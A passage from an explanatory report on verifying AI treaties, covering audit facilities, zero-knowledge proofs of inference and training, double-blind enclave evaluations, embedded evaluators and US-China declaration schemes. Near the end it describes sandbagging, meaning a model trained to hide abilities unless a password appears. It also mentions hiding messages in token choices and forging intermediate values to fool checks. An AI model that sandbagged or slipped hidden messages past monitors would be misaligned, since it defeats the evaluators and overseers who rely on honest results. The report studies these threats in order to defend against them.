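The nuclear precedents are the closest in purpose. One of them, CIVET, analysed warhead measurements on simple hardware with jointly developed software. An audit facility would have to run far more complicated software.

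Cankaya leaves open how to supply the machines with power securely and how to install each party's equipment without letting anyone tamper with it. Some device also has to feed identical data to all three groups, and the parties must be able to trust it or check it. The side-channel defences have to be much stricter than at the gateway, because even a few bits reaching the Verifier could do damage. At the gateway, a small leak may be too slow to make a secret AI project worthwhile.

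Harack and colleagues think work on building a neutral data centre could plausibly start immediately, though the main obstacles are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. They know of no civilian AI data centre that experts believe could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. The audit facility would have to withstand attacks by two such states, both of which would have helped build it.

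## Zero-knowledge proofs of AI computations

An audit facility needs guards, sensors and several sets of computers because machines there have to read the Prover's records. With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover could do the checking on its own computers and send the Verifier a file that shows it did so correctly. Cankaya would replace his auditing environment with these proofs if they became practical. Theorists have known since the 1980s that such proofs are possible, but they have needed too much computation. The amount needed fell sharply between 2024 and 2026.

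### Turning a model's answer into a statement

A language model multiplies the numbers that represent a prompt by its weights, layer after layer, until it has a score for every possible next token. Engineers call this a forward pass. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, designed a proof system for a regulator who wants to test a company's model without seeing its weights. The company's claim has the form

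C(x, w) = y,

where C is the sequence of operations in the model, x is the regulator's prompt, w is the weights and y is the answer. The regulator knows C, x and y, but only the company knows w. The proof takes five steps.

1. The Prover converts the weights to whole numbers and publishes a commitment to them.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and commits to the intermediate results that the later checks need.
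3. The Verifier sends random numbers, and the Prover has to give answers that depend on them.
4. Working backwards from the output, these answers reduce a claim about each layer to a claim about the layer before it, until only claims about the prompt and the weights are left.
5. The Verifier checks the claim about the prompt itself. The Prover proves the claim about the weights against the commitment from step 1.

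The commitment ties every proof to the same model. Without it, the Prover could use different weights each time.

### Checking a sum at one random point

Most of a forward pass consists of multiplying weights by inputs and adding up the results. The Verifier can check such a sum with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the weights are 3 and 5 and the inputs are 2 and 4, so the sum is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The Prover draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line 3 + 2t equals the first weight at t = 0 and the second at t = 1, and 2 + 2t does the same for the inputs. Multiplying the lines gives

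g(t) = (3 + 2t)(2 + 2t) = 6 + 10t + 4t².

The Prover sends this formula to the Verifier, who confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26. The Verifier then picks a random number, say t = 7, and calculates g(7) = 272. The Prover has to show that the two lines have the values 17 and 16 at t = 7, which multiply to 272.

A Prover that claimed the sum was 27 would have to send a different formula, such as 7 + 10t + 3t². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 27, but at t = 7 it gives 224. Two different formulas of this kind agree at two points at most, so if the Verifier chooses t from two billion values, the false claim goes undetected with a probability of about one in a billion. Longer sums need more rounds, but only 12 for 4,096 products, because each round halves the number of terms. Real systems choose from far more than two billion values. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) calculates an error probability of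 2⁻¹⁰³ per round for its own system, or about one in 10³¹, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The Prover must not know t when it sends the formula. In many systems, it derives t by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can produce the whole proof without waiting for the Verifier. Anyone can check the proof later without the weights. This helps a Prover facing a false accusation, because it can show the same proof to other states. Sun and colleagues assumed that the Verifier would report the result honestly.

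The example also shows how a proof can leak information about the weights. The Verifier learned that the line through the weights has the value 17 at t = 7, which gives it one equation with two unknown weights. A second proof with a different t would give it a second equation, letting it solve for both. Zero-knowledge versions of sumcheck hide these values, with negligible overhead according to Sun and colleagues. Sable does not hide them, and Solberg estimates that a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

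All this arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock. If the prime were 13, 26 would count as 0, and a Prover could pass off one as the other. Smaller primes make proofs faster, so Sable uses a prime of about two billion and adds checks that every total stays below it.

### Operations that are not sums

Between the multiplications, a model applies other operations, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Sun and colleagues handle these with a lookup table that both parties know and that lists every allowed pair of input and output. The Prover shows that each pair it used is in the table without revealing which pairs it used.

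Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the Prover's secret list is 1, 1, 3. The Prover commits to how often each entry occurs, which is 0, 2, 0 and 1 times. For any random number b,

1/(b + 1) + 1/(b + 1) + 1/(b + 3) = 2/(b + 1) + 1/(b + 3).

If the secret list also contained a 7, the left side would have an extra term, 1/(b + 7), and no set of counts could make the two sides equal except by a lucky choice of b.

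The attention mechanism, which determines how much each token influences the others, uses exponentials of so many possible inputs that a single table of them would be too large. zkLLM therefore splits each input into digits. For example, e^(−3.47) = e^(−3) × e^(−0.4) × e^(−0.07), so three tables of ten entries can replace one table of a thousand. zkLLM then checks that the results for each token add up to 1, within a small tolerance for rounding.

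Rounding also causes a more practical problem, because a proof needs exact whole numbers and companies normally use rounded arithmetic. Sable defines a whole-number version of the model down to the last bit. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two related models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

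The whole-number version may therefore be good enough for customers, but it produces different text from the ordinary version. If a data centre has answered its customers with the ordinary version, a proof about the whole-number version can't verify those answers. The Prover would have to switch its whole service to the whole-number version. Exact replay in an audit facility doesn't require this switch, because the auditor reproduces the original rounding.

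### What a proof costs

Sun and colleagues could prove an answer from a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. Cankaya puts the measured time at about 803 seconds on one AI chip. The proof is under 200 kB, and the Verifier can check it in one to three seconds. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents another system that hides the weights. According to Solberg, it proves an answer from the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

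Sable, published in November 2026, takes 92.5 seconds on one chip to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B. Per parameter and token, it is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but a proof costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Some of the speedup comes from giving up zero knowledge, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

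He also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that keeps the weights hidden. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses 16.15 billion for each token. On one Nvidia H100, it processes about 111 tokens a second in batches, or about nine seconds per 1,024-token window.

By default, however, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text in the window. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices that most chatbots make between likely tokens, or whether a reply has been cut short. Sable checks all of these. Shortened replies might be acceptable under an agreement, but unchecked choices between tokens let a Prover hide messages in its answers.

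Each party can write its own software and run it on its own machines, so the parties don't need a jointly trusted chip, but they do need to trust the software. Anthropic's team used a proof-checking program to verify the mathematics of FlashProve, but only tested the code that runs it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a way to connect proofs to the software that companies use to serve models. Every proof is exactly 8 MiB, and a laptop-class processor checks one in about 10 milliseconds, though that time comes from a small test circuit.

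### Eleven thousand proofs a day

The Prover needs to prove only the requests that the Verifier picks at random. Cankaya's system overview works out what this would achieve for 200,000 AI chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. If the Prover sets aside 100 chips to run zkLLM, or 0.05% of the total, they can produce

100 × 86,400 / 803 ≈ 10,800 proofs a day.

If no proof fails in a day, the Verifier can be 95% confident, by the usual sampling formula, that less than about 0.028% of requests were non-compliant, even though it tested only about one in 1.6 million.

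That is strong evidence against a company that routinely serves customers with an unapproved model. But 0.028% of 17 billion daily requests is still nearly five million. The test is almost useless for enforcing a rule meant to prevent even a single dangerous request, such as one for help with a weapon.

The bound also covers only requests in the record that the Verifier samples, which in Cankaya's system consists of the network gateway's hashes.

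A proof for a treaty would also have to hide more than zkLLM does. A regulator who writes the prompt already knows x and sees y, but in a treaty audit both would belong to a customer. The Prover would have to keep them secret while showing that they produce the gateway's hash. This extra step seems to require little computation. Solberg's circuit for BLAKE3, a common hash function, takes 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block. A 20 kB record has about 313 blocks, so proving its hash would add roughly a millisecond. Solberg built the circuit to make Sable's proofs smaller, and nobody seems to have tried it on gateway records.

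Cankaya's estimate for larger models is less certain. He assumes that the computation needed for a proof grows with the square root of the model's size, as it did in zkLLM's tests. A model 100 times larger would then need 1,000 chips for the same number of proofs. If the computation grew in proportion to size, it would need 10,000 chips, or 5% of the total. The newer systems give some reason for optimism, because one chip running Sable could prove about 930 requests a day, each of 4,096 tokens, and twelve could exceed the 10,800 in the example. But a single chip would reach Solberg's limit of 20,000 proofs in about three weeks, after which the Verifier might be able to work out the weights.

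### Opening parts of a committed computation

The Prover can save nearly all of this computing time by showing the Verifier only small parts of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the Prover first commits publicly to the model's weights. When it answers a prompt, it commits to every intermediate value in the forward pass. The Verifier then picks a random path through the model, with one neuron (a single number that the model calculates) in each layer. For each neuron on the path, the Prover opens the value, the weights that lead into it and the values from the layer before. The Verifier recalculates the neuron's value from those weights and earlier values, and checks that it matches the one the Prover opened.

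With Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, the Prover took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the values. zkLLM took 388.3 seconds for the same model on the same computer, about 67,000 times as long. The table compares the main systems, though the tests used different hardware.

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Proving time | Proof size | Weights hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 s | under 200 kB | Yes |
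| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | 9 s per 1,024-token window | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| Random openings | 7 billion | 5.8 ms to commit | 3.4 MB | No |

The Prover pays for the saving with its secrets. Llama-2-7B has layers of 4,096 neurons, and each proof reveals the weights that lead into one of them. After 11,000 proofs along random paths, the Verifier would have seen about

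1 − (1 − 1/4,096)^11,000 ≈ 93%

of such a layer's weights. The sampling that took one day in Cankaya's example would therefore give away most of the model. Cost thus becomes a third side of the tradeoff between transparency and security. A Prover can keep its weights secret if it pays for the computing time, or save the time if it lets the Verifier see them.

The Verifier also gets a weaker guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues designed the test mainly to catch a Prover that secretly runs a different model. They compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version, whose weights are very similar, and found measurable differences along the paths they tested, especially in the last layers. Attempts to forge the intermediate values failed in about 3.5 million path checks, but the prompts had at most ten tokens.

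A more careful forger might leave an error at only one neuron in a layer. A random path through a layer of N neurons would find it with probability at most 1/N. For N = 4,096, the Verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of detection. At 3.4 MB each, these paths would total about 42 GB, roughly three times the size of the model. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that they have no full guarantee against a Prover that can forge anything.

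They suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof for the chosen path alone, which should take much less computation than proving the whole forward pass, but they leave this to future work. The parties could also do the openings inside an audit facility, where neither side's staff would see the values. The Verifier's part took 12 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, so a small trusted device might be able to do it without an untrusted AI chip. Replay would still be the stronger check, because it covers every neuron.

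*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computations in only a randomly chosen set of a model's layers. Its tests range from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, though the result for the largest model comes from a single run. Skipping layers, like skipping neurons, can let errors go undetected. If a proof covered 8 of 80 layers, it would miss an error confined to one layer nine times in ten. The choice of layers also has to be unpredictable, but the main tests didn't use an outside source of random numbers to make it.

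### Proving a training run

Training is harder to prove because each update involves a forward pass, a gradient calculation and a change to the weights. *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, a University of Waterloo page about the research behind zkLLM, reports that proving one update takes about a minute for a network with 10 million parameters. Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model twelve times that size for 18,000 updates. Proving that many updates would take about 12.5 days even at the smaller network's rate.

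*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only training that keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small set of trainable ones. Proving each 2,048-token update takes 16.8 seconds, so 10,000 updates would take about 47 hours. The Verifier receives a final proof of about 4 MB for the whole run and can check it in under 0.2 seconds. This could suit a rule about adapting an approved model, but it wouldn't cover the model's original training.

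*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs of training for large language models. Leading models are trained on trillions of tokens, so the Verifier would probably have to rely on sampling again.

Unlike a rerun, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a declared update was correct without revealing the data or the weights to an auditor. The Verifier would still need evidence that the Prover had declared every update.

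### From a true statement to an obeyed rule

Most of these systems hide the weights but require the Prover to publish the architecture, including the number and sizes of its layers. The Verifier needs it to know which calculation to check. Sun and colleagues considered this disclosure a small concession because developers usually described their architectures in technical reports. Leading developers now often keep such details secret, and a military would have even more reason to do so.

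Cankaya cites work by Guo, Qu, Guo and Zhang in which the Prover also commits to the architecture and reveals only the model's approximate scale. Their method applies to convolutional neural networks, which mainly process images. Nobody has shown that it would be practical for a large language model, where a proof takes a lot of computation even when the architecture is public.

The parties also have to decide what the Prover should prove. A proof that an answer came from the committed model can show that the Prover used an approved model, provided the commitment is on an agreed list, but not that the model deserved approval. Anchuri and colleagues assume that someone has made the commitment correctly at the end of training. A Prover could just as easily commit to a model that it trained with forbidden data or too much computing power, and all its proofs would be valid.

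Rules about how a model is used are even harder to verify. If an agreement banned help with designing weapons, the Prover could run agreed screening software on the secret prompt and answer, and prove that the software found no violation. This might double the computation needed for the proof if the software were itself a large model. The software could also be wrong. In an audit facility, the parties could send doubtful cases to human assessors, but with a zero-knowledge proof nobody on the Verifier's side ever sees the text.

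Each proof also covers only one computation, so the Prover could give a valid proof for every request the Verifier picks while training a secret model on chips whose work never enters the record.

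## Testing a secret model with secret tests

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a model on an approved list, but someone has to test the model before it goes on the list. The developer (here the Prover) wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the evaluator (the Verifier) wants to keep the test questions secret, since the questions may be dangerous and the developer could prepare the model for them.

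Models often learn test questions by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. An evaluator that tests a model through the company's ordinary online service shows the company every question and has to trust the company not to keep them. The evaluator could keep its test secret if it had the model's weights, but companies are reluctant to hand those over. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights for this purpose.

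### How both inputs stay hidden

They propose running the test in a secure enclave, the protected part of a chip used in confidential computing. The procedure has six steps.

1. One party rents a server with an enclave. It can switch the server off but has no other special powers.
2. Each party requests an attestation and compares it with the hash of the software it expects.
3. If necessary, each party uploads a mock version of its secret, such as invented questions, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
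4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code. Both send everything encrypted, and only the enclave can decrypt it.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the model on the questions, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The attestation in step 2 is useful only if both parties know which program the hash identifies. They can find out by compiling the public source code themselves, provided that compiling it always produces exactly the same program and therefore the same hash. Engineers call such a build reproducible.

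Step 5 is difficult when the code is also secret. Trask and colleagues let each party black out sensitive lines. Software then confirms that the hidden lines use only operations from an agreed list. These are basic operations that cannot send data out, such as adding two tables of numbers. The evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code won't leak the test questions, without learning how the model works.

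### From stand-ins to a real model

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the PySyft software for this procedure, first tried it in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues), the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

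That trial couldn't show whether organisations would trust an enclave with something valuable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither party had used the enclave to protect its actual secrets.

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced a Google DeepMind pilot in which both the model and the test prompts stayed secret. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

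The model's answers left the enclave, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged them. This does little harm when the public can already use the model. A military model's answers might show a rival what the model can do, so the parties would probably want to score them inside the enclave and release only the score.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence that two organisations will entrust real secrets to an enclave, but not that Gemini is safe. They acknowledge three weaknesses. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and rewriting it to allow inspection would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted the setup without seeing all of it. Outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the builds of the operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

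Google owned both the model and the cloud. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude against them, but here AVERI wanted to hide its questions from the cloud provider itself. Google also had physical access to the servers, which the cheap attacks of 2025 required. The enclave still protected AVERI's questions better than a contract alone would have. A government whose test contains dangerous information about weapons would have good reason to ask for a server in a building that the model's owner doesn't control.

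### Is the tested model the one in use?

The six steps do not prevent a developer from submitting a harmless model for testing and giving its customers a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by using commitments to link the test to the service.

The enclave hashes the model, the test code and the questions. After the test, it signs a statement linking these hashes to a single overall score and publishes the statement in a public log. To put the model into service, the developer loads the weights into another enclave, which compares their hash with the one in the log and stops if the two differ. Each customer then receives a signed statement with every answer, linking the answer to the model, the customer's question and the test score. These checks also catch accidental errors, such as deploying the wrong version.

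A public log could also help detect selective reporting. Trask and colleagues mention a leading company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. If every test had to appear in the log, outsiders would at least know that the other 26 versions had been tested.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. Their enclave worked only with ordinary processors, so producing 100,000 tokens took about 15 hours and cost $5.80, compared with about eight minutes and $0.12 on an AI chip without an enclave.

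| | 2024 pilot | Attestable Audits | 2026 pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Test | 5 rows of biology data | 500 prompts from each of 3 benchmarks | Unreleased safety prompts |
| Real secrets | None | None | On both sides |
| Overhead | Under 5% (cited, not measured) | About 48 times the cost on an AI chip | Under 5% (cited, not measured) |

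The paper's summary gives the extra cost as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost on ordinary processors without an enclave, $2.61 per 100,000 tokens. Adding the enclave roughly doubles that. Schnabl and colleagues expect a finished version on AI chips with built-in protection to cost perhaps five times the normal amount. The two pilots used such a chip, Nvidia's H100, and their write-ups cite a much smaller overhead.

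Enclave overhead matters more for the service than for the test, because the test runs once but this design also requires every answer to every customer to come from an enclave. Trask and colleagues note that the largest models now need many chips, and name protected clusters of chips as the next step. A developer that won't run its whole service this way could commit to the tested weights and let the Verifier check a sample of answers against them, by replay or zero-knowledge proof.

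The link is weaker if the enclave is too small for the full model. Schnabl and colleagues let the developer test a compressed version, and the enclave certifies that it came from the full one. But the compressed Llama answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. If a rule banned models above a certain level of ability, a developer could pass with the compressed version and deploy a full version that exceeds the limit.

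Even an exact match covers only what the enclave hashed. Customers may use the same weights with a search engine or other tools that the test didn't include. Any update to the weights also changes the hash, so a developer that updates its model every few weeks would need a new test each time.

The parties also have to choose which chip maker to trust. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' enclaves, so each party can rely on the attestation it prefers. This makes a false result harder to produce but the secrets less safe, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

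### Who watches the watchers?

The Prover has to worry that a secret test may have a hidden purpose. Harack and colleagues give the example of a Verifier that tests whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The result could reveal a vulnerability in the Prover's forces. The Prover will want something to check the test, but then someone has to check the checker, and so on. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem and offer ideas but no solution.

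The list of permitted operations stops hidden code from sending data out on its own, but it doesn't help much here because the answer about camouflage would leave as part of the approved result.

Harack and colleagues recommend building the test infrastructure in the open, rewarding people who find flaws, and keeping only the test content secret. Open scoring code would make spying harder. Suppose a test has 500 questions, one of them about camouflage, and the enclave releases only the number of correct answers. The Verifier can't tell from a score of 312 whether the model got the camouflage question right. But if the Verifier could repeat the test without that question and the score fell to 311, it would know the model had answered correctly. The Verifier should therefore have to commit to its questions in advance, and the parties should limit how often it can run similar tests.

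The parties could also run a public program inside the enclave that reads every secret question and reports only whether the questions fit the declared subject. The Verifier could study the program and word a question to get past it, but Harack and colleagues argue that the check would at least make cheating harder and more expensive.

They also suggest replacing random parts of the secret test with open material that both parties developed. If a model scored 62% on open chemistry questions and 20% on secret questions that were supposedly similar, the parties would have reason to doubt the Verifier's description. The comparison could expose a test that was mostly about something else, but it would probably miss five camouflage questions among 500, since they can change the score by at most one percentage point.

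Several states could write secret tests for the same ability, compare the results, and look more closely at any test whose results differed from the rest. Reviewers from a neutral state could also read the questions. This may be the strongest check for a short test, because a person can read all 500 questions and notice the odd ones. But the Verifier would have to trust those reviewers with questions that may be dangerous.

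The Prover can always refuse a test, but if the test is reasonable, other states may take the refusal as a sign that the Prover is breaking the rules. Harack and colleagues expect the Prover and the Verifier to go back and forth over what to reveal, and say it is unclear where this would end.

### Letting people in

A company can also let outside evaluators work inside its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI and made embedding such evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

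Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Binding agreements cover the team, which can't share its work even with METR colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects.

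Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand that METR remove details in narrowly defined categories. METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what was removed. These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

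METR has the highest of three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require removals |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has first-level access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported in October that OpenAI would let third parties evaluate its models too, but gave no terms.

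People can follow up a surprising result, look into an incident or ask an employee why a test went wrong, while an enclave can only run code that both parties approved. But METR's staff use Anthropic's computers, so their tests may be less secret than AVERI's were. Anthropic's secrets also depend on six people keeping agreements that an American court can enforce, and China and the United States would have no such court to enforce an agreement between them.

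Anthropic also chose its evaluators, and CNA notes that experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit Anthropic, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. His concern is reasonable, but six people with broad access may still find problems that a fixed list of questions would miss.

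### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work. A committee of the company's board receives the auditor's reports and must make sure the company fixes any problems.

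The accord is one page long and leaves most details open, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable when the companies choose who examines them. Since the signing, officials from Trump's AI task force have met the companies and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

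Enclaves could make these audits easier to compare. One auditor could run the same secret test on all six companies' models without showing the companies the questions or holding their models' weights. NIST plans to work with OpenMined on evaluations like this, which protect both AI developers and the owners of the test data. It plans to use the results in developing voluntary standards.

### What a secure test can still miss

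An enclave can guarantee that the agreed test ran on the agreed model, but the test may be poor. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 500 questions, the evaluator can be 95% confident, by the usual sampling formula, that it would answer fewer than 0.6% of such questions dangerously. This bound holds only for questions of the same kind, asked in the same way. A user who rephrases them or spends a week working with the model may get very different answers.

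A model may also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues describe a developer who trains a model to hide most of its abilities unless the prompt contains a password. Even if the password is only eight random lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, so an evaluator is very unlikely to find it by asking questions. The hashes of the tested and deployed models would still match, and every attestation would be valid.

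Finding such a password may require inspecting the training code and data, which are among the Prover's most sensitive secrets. Harack and colleagues also suggest using the Prover's secret algorithm to train small models on known data. The results would indicate how capable a large model should be, so it would be suspicious if the large model scored far below that. This is easier inside an audit facility than through a test of the finished model alone, and it requires much more cooperation from the Prover.

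## What a United States-China agreement would ask each side to reveal

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a demanding example in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and allow monitoring of it. The agreement would permit runs of any size, provided that those above the threshold were declared. Both countries could still build more powerful models, but they would give up the chance to surprise each other.

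Daley thinks the United States and China might both want a duty to declare if neither expected a small lead to become permanent and both feared having to catch up in an emergency. A state that expected its lead to be decisive would have no reason to give warning. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A duty to declare meets that objection better than a cap does, because it leaves the weaker party free to catch up.

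### What the declarations would give away

National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical body run by both states would receive narrowly defined reports, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if the two didn't match. Most of the inferences in this table are Daley's.

| What each state shows | Why the other needs it | What the other could infer |
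| --- | --- | --- |
| Date and size of a planned run | To get the warning | How fast the developers work and when to expect a new model |
| Number of covered chips | To limit what could go undeclared | How much computing power the state could mobilise, and how fast |
| How the chips are connected and used | To recognise one run split into several jobs | Bottlenecks, and which sites do national security work |
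| Parts of the training workload | To confirm the declared size | How a laboratory organises its most valuable process |
| Breakdowns and repairs | To explain idle chips | How reliable the state's computers are |

Even a short declaration can reveal a lot. Suppose a state declares a run of 10²⁷ operations lasting 90 days, which is about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If its rival assumes that an H100 runs at 40% of its full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it can estimate that the run needs about 320,000 H100s. If the declaration also gives the number of chips as 400,000, the rival can calculate the efficiency instead of assuming it. It would learn that the laboratory gets only 32% of the chips' full speed, which competitors would like to know.

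The parties could declare only a range for a run's size and the quarter in which it will start. That would hide the efficiency but make the warning vaguer.

The same form would reveal different things about the two countries. A full Chinese inventory would include any smuggled chips and show how far China's own chip industry had progressed. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says China is probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and an inventory could show whether he is right. An American inventory might show which commercial data centres also work for the military.

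The Chinese government already has some of the legal powers it would need. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public. The White House accord with American companies is voluntary, so the United States government would probably need a new law.

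### Three inspections or seven

Governments have argued before over how much checking is enough. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors. These visits would also have given them chances to spy.

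Suppose, for illustration, that there are 70 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors choose among them at random. If ten are secret tests, three inspections have a 37% chance of finding at least one, and seven have a 68% chance. If only one is a secret test, the chances are 4% and 10%. Scientists can calculate these probabilities, but they can't say which is good enough. As Daley puts it, each number of inspections was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

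The two governments also never agreed on inspection procedures or the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspections.

Opponents of a complete ban could also point out that a country might evade detection by muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. How practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents stressed the assumptions that made cheating easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of being caught. Daley expects the same argument over AI, where negotiators would have to agree on how large a hidden run the checks must find, with what probability and how soon.

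### Can better checks make a deal harder?

Daley's central claim is that improving one part of verification can worsen another. The Prover fears what a rival could work out from its data, so it shares less, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Domestic opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the Prover more afraid. Better AI tools can speed up this cycle, because software that finds hidden training runs in records can also find other secrets there.

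The claim is convincing for information that one party hands over in readable form. If it hands over a list of dates and chip counts in 2027, analysts in 2035 can study the list with better software and compare it with satellite images, job advertisements and power consumption. But they will learn nothing about a record from its hash if the record was hashed together with a long random number.

Some improvements also help both parties. Exact replay in an audit facility lets the Verifier catch smaller lies and gives the Prover fewer ways to hide messages in its outputs, yet nothing extra leaves the facility. Daley agrees that a zero-knowledge proof can limit what it reveals under stated assumptions, but argues that it can't determine how much risk Washington or Beijing should accept.

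His history of nuclear testing also contains a counterexample. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Better shared instruments came before the treaty and helped to shape it. The cycle is therefore a risk that negotiators can reduce, and the 1963 dispute alone is weak evidence that it would prevent an agreement.

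Daley proposes slowing the cycle with "filterability", which means the inspected party can check what the monitoring collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement with a hostile state on the other side. He also wants experts to test claims about evasion under conditions agreed beforehand, then publish their conclusions and the remaining uncertainty, but not the methods.

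### A proposal by American and Chinese authors

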